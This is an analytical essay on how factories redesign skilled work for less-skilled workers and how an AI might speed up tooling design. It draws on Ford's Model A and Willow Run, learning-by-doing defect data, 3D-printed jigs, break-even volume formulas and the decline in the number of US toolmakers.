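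The delay was also long because, as WardsAuto points out, Ford closed the old line before it had developed the new car. The closure reportedly cost a million dollars a day in lost sales, and Chevrolet overtook Ford for the first time. An AI that had designed the car and its tools while the Model T was still selling might have saved Ford many of those months.

It would not have prevented all the trouble that followed. No company had more experience than Ford of making cars in large numbers, but its first machines for welding the two pieces of the Model A's rear axle housing made uneven welds and produced only about half as many housings as planned. Three men loaded and operated each machine by hand. Ford's engineers then developed an automatic welder that needed one operator and eventually solved both problems, so some of the redesign came after production had started. By the middle of 1928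 Ford was making up to 4,000 cars a day and still couldn't fill its orders, according to Mac's Auto Parts.

### Willow Run

In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego, which had designed the B-24 bomber. Workers there fitted the parts to each plane individually, so no two planes were alike. In his memoirs, excerpted by the consulting firm Strategos, Sorensen says he went back to his hotel, divided the bomber into units and worked out the time and floor space for each. By four in the morning he knew how to build one bomber an hour, and he sketched a mile-long plant on hotel notepaper. Ford built the plant at Willow Run, near Detroit.

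Ford's drawings of the bomber were incomplete, and some of the missing information existed only in the memories of Consolidated's foremen, according to Trainor's *How Ford's Willow Run Assembly Plant Helped Win World War II*. Before designing the tools, Ford took two bombers apart to get the rest. About a thousand people then worked around the clock for almost a year on designs that led to 1,600 machine tools and 11,000 fixtures, some of them 60 feet tall. Aircraft need so many fixtures because their thin metal flexes and has to be held in shape until workers fasten it. *The Jetmakers* explains that each basic aircraft design needed its own expensive set.

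The plant also needed more than 30,000 stamping dies, as many as eight or nine car model changes would require, according to Sherman and Shackman in *Willow Run's Glory Days*. Ford's engineers changed the product too. Consolidated had welded one landing-gear pivot from pieces of steel, and each of its nearly one hundred welds had to be X-rayed. Ford's engineers replaced it with three castings.

Sorensen's plan took one night. The table shows the rest of the schedule.

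| Date | Progress at Willow Run |
|---|---|
| April 1941 | Construction starts |
| November 1941 | Production starts |
| September 1942 | First complete bomber |
| January 1943 | 31 bombers in the month |
| June 1943 | 190 bombers in the month |
| Spring 1944 | 453 bombers in a month |

The last figure, from The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, works out at one bomber every 62 minutes. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, gives a lower peak of 428 in August 1944. Sorensen remembered the plant as meeting its schedule, but in September 1943 air force officials were so worried about deliveries that they seriously suggested the government take over its management.

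Much of the delay came from changes to the bomber. Combat kept revealing things the air force wanted to improve, and each change could mean altering tools Ford had just finished. Early in 1943, Ford and the air force agreed that the plant would build more predictable versions and workers at separate modification centres would alter the finished planes. An AI that could redesign a product every week would cause the same delays on a line like this, unless it saved up its improvements.

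Sources disagree about how well Ford's steel dies worked. Trainor writes that the hard steel dies, the kind Ford used for cars, damaged the softer aluminium and that the company had to discard and redesign them. According to the museum, the steel dies were more precise, lasted longer and were perfectly safe. Both could be true if the early dies failed and the later ones worked.

Willow Run also had workforce problems. Few of the new employees had ever been in a factory. Ford's on-site school trained up to 8,000 people a week, but housing was scarce, and in a typical month as many workers left as joined. So we can't tell from Willow Run how long the tooling alone would have delayed a plant with a stable workforce.

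Other wartime aircraft plants also took a long time. The official history gives these averages.

| Project | Months to full production |
|---|---|
| Build a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Switch a plant to a different aircraft | 28 |
| Build a new engine plant | 23 |
| Convert a car engine factory to aircraft engines | About 23 |
| Expand a plant already in production | 21 |

Converting an engine factory took as long as building one because making the special machinery took about as long as putting up the building. A plant that switched to a different aircraft lost less than 28 months of production, since it usually kept making the old model while it prepared for the new one. A new assembly plant took 18 months to complete its first acceptable plane, longer than the year Vickery allowed for a shipyard. Willow Run completed its first bomber about 17 months after construction started,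 which was close to the average, and most of its delays came afterwards.

Redesigning the work was slow, but it may still have been quicker than training people to build aircraft the old way. *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history, says the unskilled workers on the new lines "probably could never have been trained in time, if at all" in the varied skills of a 1939 aircraft worker. This is the historians' judgement rather than an observed result, because no plant tried to produce bombers on this scale by training alone.

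### Seventy defects per car

The average new aircraft plant took another 13 months to get from its first acceptable plane to full production. During this period, called the ramp-up, people remove the faults from a new line and output climbs to the planned level. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) examines a ramp-up at a car plant in much more detail than was possible for the 1940s. The carmaker had just redesigned the car, rearranged the line, bought new equipment and put its workers into teams. The tooling then stayed largely the same for the year of the study, so new machines can't explain the improvement, though they might at the wartime shipyards.

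The plant's computers recorded problems at several hundred operations on each of nearly 200,000 cars. Workers had already spent a few weeks practising on prototypes, but the first cars in the study still had about 70 defects each. That fell to about 20 after eight weeks and about 10 by the end of the year. (The paper's introduction gives the eight-week fall as more than 80 percent, but a fall from 70 to 20 is about 70 percent.) Inspectors who examined a sample of finished cars found a similar improvement, so the workers had not merely stopped reporting problems.

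Levitt and colleagues fitted this equation to the figures:

D = A · E^β

D is the number of defects per car, E is the number of cars built so far and A is a constant. They estimated β at about −0.3, so each doubling of the number of cars built cut defects per car by about 19 percent, and each tenfold increase cut them by half.

Adding calendar time to the equation did not explain any more of the improvement, which suggests that the plant improved by building cars. But the link with output could partly reflect how managers run a new line. Levitt and colleagues point out that a firm may choose to build slowly at first because it is still solving problems. If solving those problems drives the improvement, an AI that solved them faster could shorten the ramp-up without the plant having to build more cars first.

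A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had spent only the previous week watching the first shift at their future stations. From the start, they had slightly fewer defects than the first shift had by then, and over the year they averaged 5 to 10 percent fewer. According to Chicago Booth, Syverson's business school, they were probably less experienced, because workers at the plant got their choice of shift largely by seniority and most senior workers chose the first.

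If the first shift had improved mainly because its workers became more skilful, the second shift should have started with far more defects. So most of the improvement was probably in the line and how managers ran it. According to Chicago Booth, each team looked after five consecutive operations and wrote problems on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers worked out solutions with the team, such as moving the tools or regrouping the steps. The first shift had therefore helped redesign the jobs before the second shift arrived.

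Other details fit this explanation. Stations that gave trouble on one shift tended to give trouble on the other, which had different workers. When more workers than usual were absent, defects rose only slightly. But when the plant introduced a second version of the car, it started with many more defects than the first version had by then, even though the workers had months of practice, and it took four weeks to catch up. A third version never caught up, and in the last twelve weeks of the year it still had about 16 defects per car, while the other two had about 8. Part of what the plant had learned applied only to one version of the car, just as a jig fits only one product.

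The second-shift workers were not complete novices, though, since they had places in the plant's seniority system and had presumably built cars before. Their week of watching was also a form of instruction. Some of the improvement may also have come from suppliers sending better parts, which would have helped both shifts equally.

The worst fifth of the stations produced about 90 percent of the defects in the first third of the year, and the plant's computers recorded which stations they were. An AI reading those records could have suggested a solution the same day, so the plant wouldn't have had to wait up to two weeks for the managers' visit. Somebody would still have had to move the tools and build more cars to see whether the solution worked.

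### Printed jigs and soft dies

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital file, so a factory can have a tool without waiting for someone to machine it. Stratasys, which makes 3D printers, claims that its customers have cut lead times for dies by 60 to 80 percent and costs by 50 to 70 percent, compared with machining. Some tools take less than a day to print.

General Motors needed a tool to join the inner and outer panels around a car's rear wheel. According to Stratasys, machining the tool from aluminium took more than ten weeks, and any change added further delay. GM printed the tool in plastic instead. If this saved as much time as Stratasys claims printing saves for dies, ten weeks would become two to four.

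These figures come from a seller, and sellers don't usually advertise the jobs that went badly. The figures also cover tools that customers chose to print, presumably because printing suited them. A fairer test would be to take the next fifty tools a factory needed, whatever they were, and count the failed prints, the finishing work and the tools that somebody had to machine anyway.

The bracket's drill jig would suit 3D printing well. The workshop could print the body overnight and press in four ready-made steel sleeves, because a drill would soon wear away a plastic hole. Common plastic printers are accurate to a few tenths of a millimetre, which is good enough for ordinary bolts in slightly oversized holes but not for parts that have to fit closely. Stratasys recommends printing for designs that change late, which makes sense here. If the customer moves a hole, somebody edits the file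 and prints another jig, which takes perhaps a day longer, rather than weeks longer, than telling a worker the new position.

Dies and molds are harder to print because they have to withstand much more force and heat. Printed plastic is usually weaker between its layers, bends under a heavy load and softens when hot. Parts also take longer to cool in a plastic injection mold because plastic conducts heat slowly. Printing the mold in metal avoids most of these problems, but its surfaces usually still need machining. Most printers also can't make anything bigger than the space inside them, so a 60-foot fixture like those at Willow Run would have to be printed in many pieces and then accurately aligned.

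Wear matters most in long production runs. In Stratasys's own tests, printed forming tools lasted for hundreds of cycles with little or no sign of wear, but car factories need far more cycles than that. They can buy "soft" tooling, which is machined from materials that are cheaper and easier to cut than hardened steel. ABIS Mould estimates that soft dies for a front wing cost $80,000 to $150,000 and last for only 5,000 to 15,000 parts, while a full production set costs $500,000 to $1 million. One shift at the plant in the defect study could build 2,000 to 2,500 cars a week, so it would wear out a soft die in roughly two to seven weeks.

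That might still be long enough for a carmaker to start the line with soft dies and begin fixing the line's faults while toolmakers finish the hard ones, though the hard dies would need their own trials. Whether the extra set is worth buying depends on the number of cars.

### Where an AI could save time

In 1914 Ford had 59 people drawing machine tools and fixtures, according to Assembly Magazine. Another 40 made patterns for castings, and nearly 800 forged, cast and built the tools, 300 of them in outside shops. An AI without a body could have taken over only the drawing, which occupied about 7 percent of these people.

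At Willow Run, by contrast, a thousand people spent most of a year on tool design. A fast enough AI could have saved months by letting the toolrooms start on the later fixtures much sooner. It would still have needed measurements from the two dismantled bombers, because some dimensions were missing from the drawings and couldn't be worked out from them.

The Fabricator's example suggests an even larger saving for an ordinary die. If the whole job takes 20 weeks and the argument over the tight bends takes up 65 percent of that time, an AI that spotted the problem on the first day and persuaded the customer would cut the job to seven weeks. The saving would be much smaller on a well-run job.

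Software already does some of this. Siemens sells programs that automate parts of the design of complex dies, model the sheet as it leaves each press and check whether a part can be formed at all, according to its *Stamping die design*. Siemens doesn't say how many weeks this saves. Die shops that use such programs already have some of the benefit, so a better AI may add less than a comparison with hand drawing would suggest.

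Better simulation should also reduce the rounds of correction. It can't eliminate the trial, because steel varies from batch to batch and somebody has to press the real metal to find out how far it springs back. Scheduling is more promising. An AI could find a toolroom with a free machine, order steel before the last details are settled, and flag that a tool will need a four-month sea voyage while there is still time to have it made nearer the factory.

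The machining and hand polishing would remain, and they would become a bigger problem if many companies redesigned their work at once, because they would all be waiting for the same toolrooms and scarce toolmakers. World War II suggests that the supply of machinery, at least, can catch up with demand. A shortage of machine tools was holding back American arms production in 1941, but by mid-1943 the country had a substantial surplus. That was three years after President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, and the government had paid for almost nine-tenths of the investment in aircraft plants.

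## How many units must be made before redesign pays

The wartime government could justify paying for so much machinery because it wanted tens of thousands of aircraft. A customer who wants ten of something usually does better to hire people who already know how to make it. The break-even volume, above which redesigning the work costs less than using skilled workers, lies somewhere in between.

### Two illustrations

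Let F be the fixed cost of the redesign, including design, tooling and trials. Let S be what a unit costs when skilled workers make it, and R what it costs when novices make it on the redesigned job. Making N units costs S × N the old way and F + R × N the new way. The two are equal when

N = F / (S − R)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a redesign costs $60,000 and cuts the cost of a unit from $50 to $20. It saves $30 a unit, so it breaks even at 2,000 units. The workshop could instead print simple fixtures for $6,000. These leave the novice with more to do, so a unit costs $26, but they break even at only 250 units.

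| Units | Skilled workers | Printed fixtures | Full redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | $8,600 | $62,000 |
| 250 | $12,500 | $12,500 | $65,000 |
| 2,000 | $100,000 | $58,000 | $100,000 |
| 9,000 | $450,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| 20,000 | $1,000,000 | $526,000 | $460,000 |

At 2,000 units, the full redesign costs the same as using skilled workers, but the printed fixtures would save $42,000. If the fixtures last, the full redesign is the cheapest choice only above 9,000 units.

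The redesign also takes time to prepare. In another invented example, a skilled team makes 10 units a week and can start at once, while a redesigned line takes 20 weeks to prepare and then makes 60 a week. After t weeks the team has made 10t units and the line 60(t − 20). These are equal when t is 24, so the line catches up in week 24, at 240 units. In general, if the team makes a units a week, the line makes b, and preparation takes T weeks,

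t = b × T / (b − a)

At these rates, the line catches up 1.2 weeks sooner for each week saved in preparation. If its output climbed steadily from zero to 60 over its first ten weeks, it would catch up later, in week 30, at 300 units.

The two thresholds can conflict. In the examples above, the line would finish an order for 1,000 units in about 37 weeks, compared with 100 for one skilled team, but it would cost $80,000 instead of $50,000. An AI in a hurry might pay the difference. If it could find six skilled teams, however, they would finish in 17 weeks for $50,000.

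### What the formula leaves out

Sometimes no additional skilled workers are available at any wage, as the wartime shipyards found. S is then undefined, and the alternative to redesign is not making the product. If customers will pay $80 for the unit in the first example, each one that novices make for $20 contributes $60 toward the cost of the redesign, and the full redesign pays for itself after 1,000 units instead of 2,000.

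Defects can matter more than wages. Barravecchia, Mastrogiacomo and Franceschini (2023), in *A general cost model to assess the implementation of collaborative robots*, consider a company that assembles customised aerospace actuators in batches of one or two. A collaborative robot, which works beside a person, would raise the cost of equipment from about €6 to €80 per batch but cut the initial defect rate from 15 to 5 percent. If a defect costs €10, the robot saves €1 a unit, which is too little to justify it, but if a defect costs €1,000, it saves €100 a unit and is worth having even for batches of one. The model spreads the cost of the equipment over ten years at 250 batches a year, so the result doesn't justify buying a robot to build a single actuator.

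The formula also assumes the design stays the same. If the customer changes it after 1,500 units, the workshop loses money on tooling that needed 2,000 to break even and has to pay for new tooling. Tate (2015) writes in *Lean drives modularity* that shops often scrap dedicated fixtures when a job becomes obsolete. The Fabricator therefore advises job shops, which make parts to order for other companies, to invest in a dedicated process only when they have a reliable long-term forecast.

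The cost per unit also includes training. If training a worker costs $1,500, it adds $1 a unit when the worker makes 1,500 units before leaving, but $15 when the worker makes only 100. High turnover therefore favours redesign if the employer would otherwise have to train skilled workers itself. Turnover matters less if the employer can hire skilled workers who are already trained.

### Where the threshold falls

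Published cost studies mostly compare production methods, not skilled workers with novices, but they still show how many units a company must make before expensive preparation pays for itself.

An article from the engineering society SAE (2018) gives two examples from a New Jersey metal fabricator, which presumably picked successes. When one customer raised its order for power-supply cases from 500 a month to 4,000, an $85,000 set of tooling cut the price of each case from $22 to $15. The tooling would pay for itself after about 12,000 cases, which would take two years at the old rate and three months at the new one, although the fabricator says it took four months. In the other example, a $350,000 die cut the price of a metal cage for circuit boards from $125 to $55, and so broke even at 5,000 cages.

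*Optimization of Additive Manufacturing for Mass Production Through Standardized Modularity Strategy* (Petruse, Pîrvu and Bodea, 2025) estimates that 3D printing a small plastic part costs €2.63 however many the factory makes. Molding it costs €3.71 each for 10,000 parts and €2.02 each for 20,000, so molding becomes cheaper at about 15,000 parts.

Petruse and colleagues also give a realistic threshold based on time. Printing takes 5 weeks to prepare and molding takes 15, but a mold then produces a part every 30 seconds. Including preparation, twenty printers would deliver 10,000 parts in 9.6 weeks, compared with 15.5 weeks for the mold. Petruse and colleagues estimate that molding catches up at around 30,000 parts, though their own printing times imply about 24,000.

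The volume that matters is the number of units that share the same tooling. 3D Printing Industry describes a study at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea that put the crossover between 3D printing and molding at 10,263 identical parts. Making 10,000 parts in 50 designs of 200 each would require 50 molds, which would cost about $4 million in total. Printing the same parts would cost about $80,000 at the study's cheapest rate.

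In another of their cases, Barravecchia and colleagues look at a company that assembles electric motors for farm machinery in 150 batches a year. Assembly by hand is cheapest for batches of fewer than 6 motors, a collaborative robot for 6 to 21, and full automation for more than 21. Six motors a batch comes to 9,000 over the equipment's ten-year life. The model uses the same hourly wage with and without the robot, so it leaves out any saving from employing less skilled people.

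The volume needed can be far higher for tiny, cheap products. At the electronics company Omron, dedicated machines worked well for more than a million parts a month but were a poor investment below 100,000, according to Ishikawa and Matsumoto's *Development of a new system using extraordinarily small self-controlled run robot*. More than 80 percent of the products in their business started below that level. The engineers built a slower line for switches, with small carriers running on plastic rails from a toy manufacturer. This halved both the investment and the time needed to build the line.

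### Working in small numbers

Companies that make many variants can rarely give each one its own production line. *Mixed Production System of High-mix Low-volume Products* (Kashiwakura, Tada and Aoki, 2018) describes an OKI plant in Japan that makes cash machines and related equipment. The plant used to have a separate line for each product, but half of the lines stood idle in quiet periods, and workers lost proficiency every time they switched products.

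OKI replaced these with lines that can each make sixteen products. Shelves rotate to bring round the small parts for the next product, large parts arrive as kits, and a tablet shows the steps. Production efficiency rose by 50%. Workers then had to walk further to fetch large parts, so OKI built a driverless cart. The company changed the parts supply and the instructions together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the gain.

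Canon and Sony moved back towards skilled work as electronic products became more varied and had shorter lives. According to ASME's *The Seru Method Is Changing Manufacturing*, they replaced assembly lines with seru, a method in which small groups of highly trained workers assemble products in cells that managers can quickly rearrange. The Japanese manufacturer DaikyoNishikawa uses both approaches. One person builds the whole product when volumes fluctuate and models are mixed, while several people divide the work when the company needs many units of the same product. This is consistent with the break-even formula.

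Even prototype shops, which have the lowest volumes, use fixtures. Welding Journal (2016) describes a designer who donated his skills to plan an elaborate set of modular and custom fixtures, good enough for a long production run, for a single solar car chassis. If design labour is free, F can be small enough for redesign to make sense even for one unit.

An AI could often provide that free design labour. In an example from Stratasys, the electronics maker Digi could have saved a minute per circuit board by buying machined masks to cover parts of the board during coating. It made boards in small batches, and its engineers always had more important work than arranging for the masks. They tried the idea only after the company got its own 3D printer. Many small workshops would probably benefit from jigs they have never found the time to design.

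Repair work is harder to redesign because the next fault may be different from the last. Manufacturers can simplify some repairs, though not fixing a corroded pipe behind a wall, by making units that are easy to replace. Almost anyone can change a printer cartridge, though few people could repair one. The manufacturer can spread the cost of the design over millions of cartridges, even if each customer changes one only occasionally.

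Several English companies tried to build enough houses in factories for the redesign to pay. The insurer Legal & General planned to make 3,500 homes a year at its Yorkshire plant. Building's *How big a blow is the closure of L&G’s flagship factory* reports that the company stopped production in 2023, after losing at least £174 million, because it could not secure enough orders.

Jonatan Pinkse, a professor of strategy, told a parliamentary inquiry that other firms had failed because they too had to spread the cost of a factory over too few homes (transcript in House of Lords Built Environment Committee, *Modern methods of construction*, 2023). Skilled builders were scarce, so the firms had trained their own workers and had a good reason to redesign the work, but that did not bring in enough orders.

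Wallace, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods of Construction (MMC)*, counted 8,096 homes in 134 completed English schemes that used factory-made modules or panels, or about 60 homes per scheme. The Legal & General plant alone would have needed 58 schemes of that size every year. Factory building seems to suit apartment blocks better than low-rise houses, as a block may repeat the same room hundreds of times on one site. Morby (2024) reports in *Government wasted millions on failed MMC housing push* that the parliamentary committee found clear benefits for apartment blocks but criticised the government for backing factory-built low-rise houses.

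### Sharing the fixed cost

A company can also reach the threshold by using one fixture for a family of similar parts. Suppose the $60,000 redesign from the first illustration can serve ten kinds of bracket if each kind has its own $2,000 adapter. The fixed cost is then $80,000. At a saving of $30 a unit, the company breaks even at 2,667 brackets in all, or about 267 of each kind, instead of 2,000 of each. SAE adds that suppliers often keep a library of simple tools and may lend them to customers for free.

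A technician builds a modular fixture by attaching standard supports, locating pins and clamps to a plate with a regular grid of holes, and can take it apart after the job, according to Carr Lane's *Why You Need Modular Fixturing*. In *Modular fixturing pros and cons* (Anderson, 2017), a Carr Lane engineer says a shop can put a fixture together in a day. According to Cutting Tool Engineering, engineers can test a prototype within days using modular fixtures, whereas a dedicated fixture can take weeks.

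Smith (1998) reports advice from another Carr Lane company to charge each job one-hundredth of the price of the modular parts, because the shop will use them about a hundred times. The shop would therefore charge a job $50 for a fixture containing $5,000 of parts, plus the labour of assembling it. It pays for that labour again each time the job comes back, so a dedicated fixture is better for work that repeats often.

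Some modular plates have a letter and number beside each hole. This could suit an AI directing novices well, because almost anyone can follow an instruction like "put a pin in hole C7". The AI would choose the positions, and the finished fixture would hold each part in place without further advice. Someone would still have to check for chips and loose clamps.

Modular fixtures tend to be bulkier than dedicated ones, and Anderson reports that different makers use different hole spacings, so a shop can end up with parts that don't fit together. More adaptable equipment can also cost more than it saves. Erdem (2017) writes in *Flexible Fixtures* that manufacturers still rely mainly on dedicated fixtures, partly because flexible ones have often raised costs. But his experiments were in the car and aerospace industries, so his conclusions may not apply to a shop that makes only three of a part.

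Standard components can make even a unique product easier to build. The pipes in an old house may be unlike those in any other, but a plumber can join them with the same push-fit connectors used in other houses. Factories make these connectors by the million, and they need no soldering. An AI planning a one-off project could look for a design made almost entirely of standard parts, and might accept a heavier or uglier result.

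### One-off jobs for an AI

Much of the physical work an AI might want done would still involve too few units to justify redesign. It might need a prototype, an unusual piece of experimental equipment, a repair to a broken machine, or new machinery fitted into an old building. Modular fixtures and standard parts could reduce the skill required, but the AI would have to find a skilled person or coach a novice through the rest. A hundred identical server halls would justify redesign because all of them could use the same templates and kits.

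Tooling is mostly one-off work. A workshop that wants a hundred thousand brackets needs only one die to stamp them, so the volume justifies redesigning the operator's job but not the toolmaker's.

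## Skilled jobs that remain on deskilled production lines

Once toolmakers have built the six-station die for the brackets, a novice can feed in the strip. But punches wear, presses break down and steel varies, so the workshop still needs some skilled people.

Suppose brackets start coming off the press with ragged edges around one hole. The operator may notice, or an inspector may find the fault with a gauge. The machine setter, who installs the die and adjusts the press for each job, checks whether anything has moved. If a bearing in the press has worn, a maintenance technician fixes it, but if a punch is blunt, a toolmaker takes the die apart and regrinds the punch. When punches keep going blunt, a process engineer investigates and may discover that the supplier has changed the steel.

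| Role | While the line runs | When something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and die maker | Builds new tools, sharpens worn ones | Refits or repairs the die |
| Machine setter | Changes tools and settings between jobs | Finds the setting that has drifted |
| Maintenance technician | Services the machines | Diagnoses and repairs breakdowns |
| Process engineer | Plans and improves the steps | Traces faults that keep coming back |
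| Inspector | Measures samples and checks gauges | Works out which parts are bad |
| Rework specialist | Corrects the odd bad part | Saves what can be saved of a bad batch |
| Supervisor | Assigns and trains people | Decides whether to stop, and whom to call |

In a small shop, one person may do several of these jobs. Redesign can also reduce the number of workers they require. In 1918 Ford employed 37 men to straighten camshafts that had warped during heat treatment, according to *My Life and Work*. Some of its workers experimented for about a year and developed an oven in which the shafts could not warp. By 1921 the whole operation needed eight men, although output was much larger.

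Ford also changed the job of the tool hardener, an expert who had judged the temperature of hot steel himself. The company measured the heat with an instrument that the man at the furnace never saw, and he followed coloured lights instead. The lights are informational in Kirsh's terms, so a perfect adviser could replace them. The case is encouraging for AI-directed labour because a signal replaced an expert's judgement, though somebody still had to know the right temperature and keep the instrument accurate.

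### Ford's toolmakers

Henry Ford denied that his company had taken the skill out of work, and said it had put a higher skill into planning, management and tool building. His skilled men were toolmakers, machinists, patternmakers and "experimental workmen". They did not build cars themselves but, he said, made it "easy for others to produce them".

The numbers partly support him. In 1914, about 600 people designed and made tools inside the company, equal to about 4 percent of the jobs at Highland Park. The full share of skilled workers was higher, since this count leaves out repairmen and inspectors. It also leaves out designers at the machine-tool companies. The Henry Ford's *Ingersoll Milling Machine and Mass Production at Highland Park* describes how they worked with Ford's specialists to develop and keep improving the factory's equipment. By 1939, the company had at times employed as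 many as 6,000 men to make machines, tools and dies, according to the newspaper article *Mass Production*.

In Ford's list of training times, only 1 percent of jobs took more than a year to learn. This may be lower than the 4 percent because the list counts kinds of job instead of people. Ford had classified 7,882 different jobs, so 1 percent would be about 79 kinds of job, and toolmaking alone employed hundreds of people.

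The same list shows that the average Ford worker needed far less skill than a craftsman, and that a few jobs required nearly all the skill that remained. If each job took the middle of its range to learn, the average was about six weeks, and the 15 percent of jobs that took at least a month accounted for about 95 percent of all training time.

Ford trained some of his skilled workers by promoting them. Newcomers started in the least skilled of three classes, and the best could move up through the others into toolmaking or supervision. He also used skills that workers already had. New workers could file a card naming their old trade, and when Ford wanted a Swiss watchmaker, he used the cards to find one who was running a drill press. An AI looking for skilled people could begin by asking everyone on the line what they used to do.

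Some operators on deskilled jobs also knew things that the engineers did not. The tool in one Polish workman's machine had been wearing out after four or five cuts. He spoke no English, but he indicated that it would last longer at a different angle, and he was right. Another, also on a drill press, made a small fixture that saved handling the part after drilling, and the company adopted it generally. Ford picked these stories to praise his suggestion system, but they agree with what Kusterer found among operators in the paper-products plant.

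### How many toolmakers are left

The United States had 56,700 tool and die makers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* (2026), but the bureau's household survey found only 29,000. The difference is probably mostly in job titles. Some people whom employers report as toolmakers presumably tell the survey that they are machinists, who do similar work making precision metal parts of all kinds. The two sources nearly agree on the total for both occupations, which is 345,000 in the first and 338,000 in the second.

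The household survey also covers other skilled roles. These figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics are for the whole country in 2025.

| Occupation | People | Median age |
|---|---|---|
| Production supervisors | 749,000 | 44.4 |
| Inspectors, testers and sorters | 737,000 | 41.9 |
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 329,000 | 45.5 |
| Machinists | 309,000 | 45.7 |
| Machinery maintenance workers | 67,000 | 46.5 |
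| Millwrights, who install and move machinery | 45,000 | Not published |
| Tool and die makers | 29,000 | Not published |
| All production occupations | 7,889,000 | 42.5 |

Without the inspectors, whose work ranges from sorting to precise measurement, the skilled roles in the table make up about 18 percent of production and machinery-maintenance workers. This is only a rough guide to a modern factory, because the total includes bakers and laundry workers and the skilled group excludes welders.

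Toolmakers are rare even among these workers, making up somewhere between one in 140 and one in 270 production workers. They are also older. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* shows that about 53 percent were 55 or over in 2024 and about 45 percent in 2025. The age groups imply a median age of about 53 to 55. These figures are uncertain because the samples are small. The estimated number of toolmakers aged 55 to 64 fell from 16,000 to 7,000 in one year, and retirement is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

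The number of full-time toolmakers fell from 120,000 in 2000 to 27,000 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the same survey. That decline is too large to be noise. Some toolmakers may have started calling themselves machinists, and some tooling work has moved abroad. The bureau expects a further 9 percent fall by 2035 because computer-controlled machine tools and other automation reduce the need for some of toolmakers' work.

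Replacing these skilled workers takes time. According to an older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics guide *How to Become a Machinist or Tool and Die Maker*, a toolmaker needs four or five years of instruction and practice to be fully trained. The newer edition says apprenticeships last several years. According to the bureau, machinery mechanics usually need at least a year of training on the job, and a millwright's apprenticeship may last up to four years.

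If an AI set out to redesign a large part of the country's manual work within a year or two, new apprentice toolmakers would finish training too late to help meet the demand for tooling. At today's demand, toolmakers' pay shows little sign of a severe shortage. The median toolmaker earned $64,050 in May 2025, 29 percent more than the median for metal and plastic workers in general.

### Does the skill shrink or move?

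Goldin and Katz offer the best-known explanation of why machinery sometimes replaces skilled people and sometimes requires more of them. Goldin and Katz (1998), in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, divide manufacturing into two parts. Skilled workers install machines and keep them running, and unskilled workers use the machines to make the product. With simpler symbols than theirs, the model is:

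M = min(a · S, b · K)

Q = g · U^α · M^(1−α)

K is the machinery a company has bought, S is its skilled labour, and M is the machinery that works. "Min" means the smaller of the two, so buying more machines achieves nothing without enough skilled people to look after them. U is unskilled labour, Q is output, and a, b and g are constants. The exponent α is the share of total cost spent on unskilled labour.

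Suppose, with invented figures, that unskilled machine operators account for 60 percent of a factory's costs (α = 0.6). The other 40 percent goes on working machinery, and a quarter of that is for skilled labour, which earns twice the unskilled wage. About 8 percent of the workers are then skilled. If a more automatic process cuts α to 0.3, the skilled share rises to about 23 percent, mainly because there are far fewer operators.

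Goldin and Katz think the skilled share of American manufacturing workers fell and then rose. The move from craft shops to factories in the nineteenth century replaced craftsmen with machines and unskilled workers. From the 1890s, industries such as oil refining and canned food adopted continuous processes, in which raw material goes in at one end and the product comes out at the other with few people in between. These processes needed mechanics to look after the equipment, so the skilled share rose.

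Their evidence is mostly about schooling. In 1940, 28 percent of young men in blue-collar factory jobs had finished high school, compared with 43 percent in oil refining and 11 percent in cotton mills. Industries that had used more machinery per worker and more purchased electricity earlier in the century generally had better-educated workers, and differences in region and age did not explain the pattern. Clock, watch and jewellery makers, who still worked much like craftsmen, were also well educated, at 35 percent.

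Evidence of an overall loss of skill, such as the census figures for 1850 to 1910, mostly covers the earlier change, which Goldin and Katz accept. They cite James and Skinner (1985), who found in data for 1850 that machinery replaced skilled workers more easily than unskilled ones. The dispute is over what happened next and what counts as skill. A high school diploma is a poor measure of whether someone can fit a die, and a follower of Braverman could accept every figure and still say that most workers had lost control of their work. The model assumes that everyone in production is unskilled, so it can't settle this dispute or account for what Kusterer's operators knew.

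Goldin and Katz quote two older books whose disagreement may matter more to a company about to redesign its work. Jerome (1934) expected machinery to need "an ever-increasing army of relatively skilled men" for installation, repair and adjustment. Anderson and Davidson (1940) thought the need was greatest when machines were new and crude and skilled machinists had to watch over them. As the machines improved, they stopped less often and eventually put many of those machinists out of work. Both views can be true if factories keep installing new kinds of machine. If an AI redesigned its production lines every few months, they would always be at the stage when the need for skilled people is greatest.

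### Two factories short of installers

In July 2023 Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors that the company's first factory in Arizona would start production in 2025 instead of 2024. He blamed a shortage of workers with the specialised experience to install equipment in a chip factory, and said TSMC was sending technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. In Goldin and Katz's model, the company had enough capital (K) but too little skilled labour (S).

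Arizona's construction unions disputed this. They accused TSMC of blaming American workers as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign ones, and complained about safety and management on the site. The two sides reached an agreement in December 2023 that covered training. The factory began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, earlier than Liu had said, and TSMC reported that its yield, the share of chips that work, was comparable to yields at its factories in Taiwan. TSMC said it was short of skilled installers and acted as if it was, but the dispute never established how much of the delay the shortage caused.

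The cause is a little clearer at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Georgia. On 4 September 2025, US immigration agents detained 475 people there, more than 300 of them South Korean. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the plant would open at least two to three months late and that most of the people it needed were not available in the United States. The shortage began in a single day, so poor planning can't explain it. But the raid also stopped ordinary construction and removed builders as well as equipment specialists, so the delay doesn't show how much the plant depended on the specialists alone.

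Both companies had plenty of experts in Asia who could have advised American workers by video, but they flew people in despite the trouble and expense. This suggests they did not think remote instruction was good enough. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an expert on a video call can watch only one or two people at a time, whereas an AI could watch everyone.

### Advising the people who fix things

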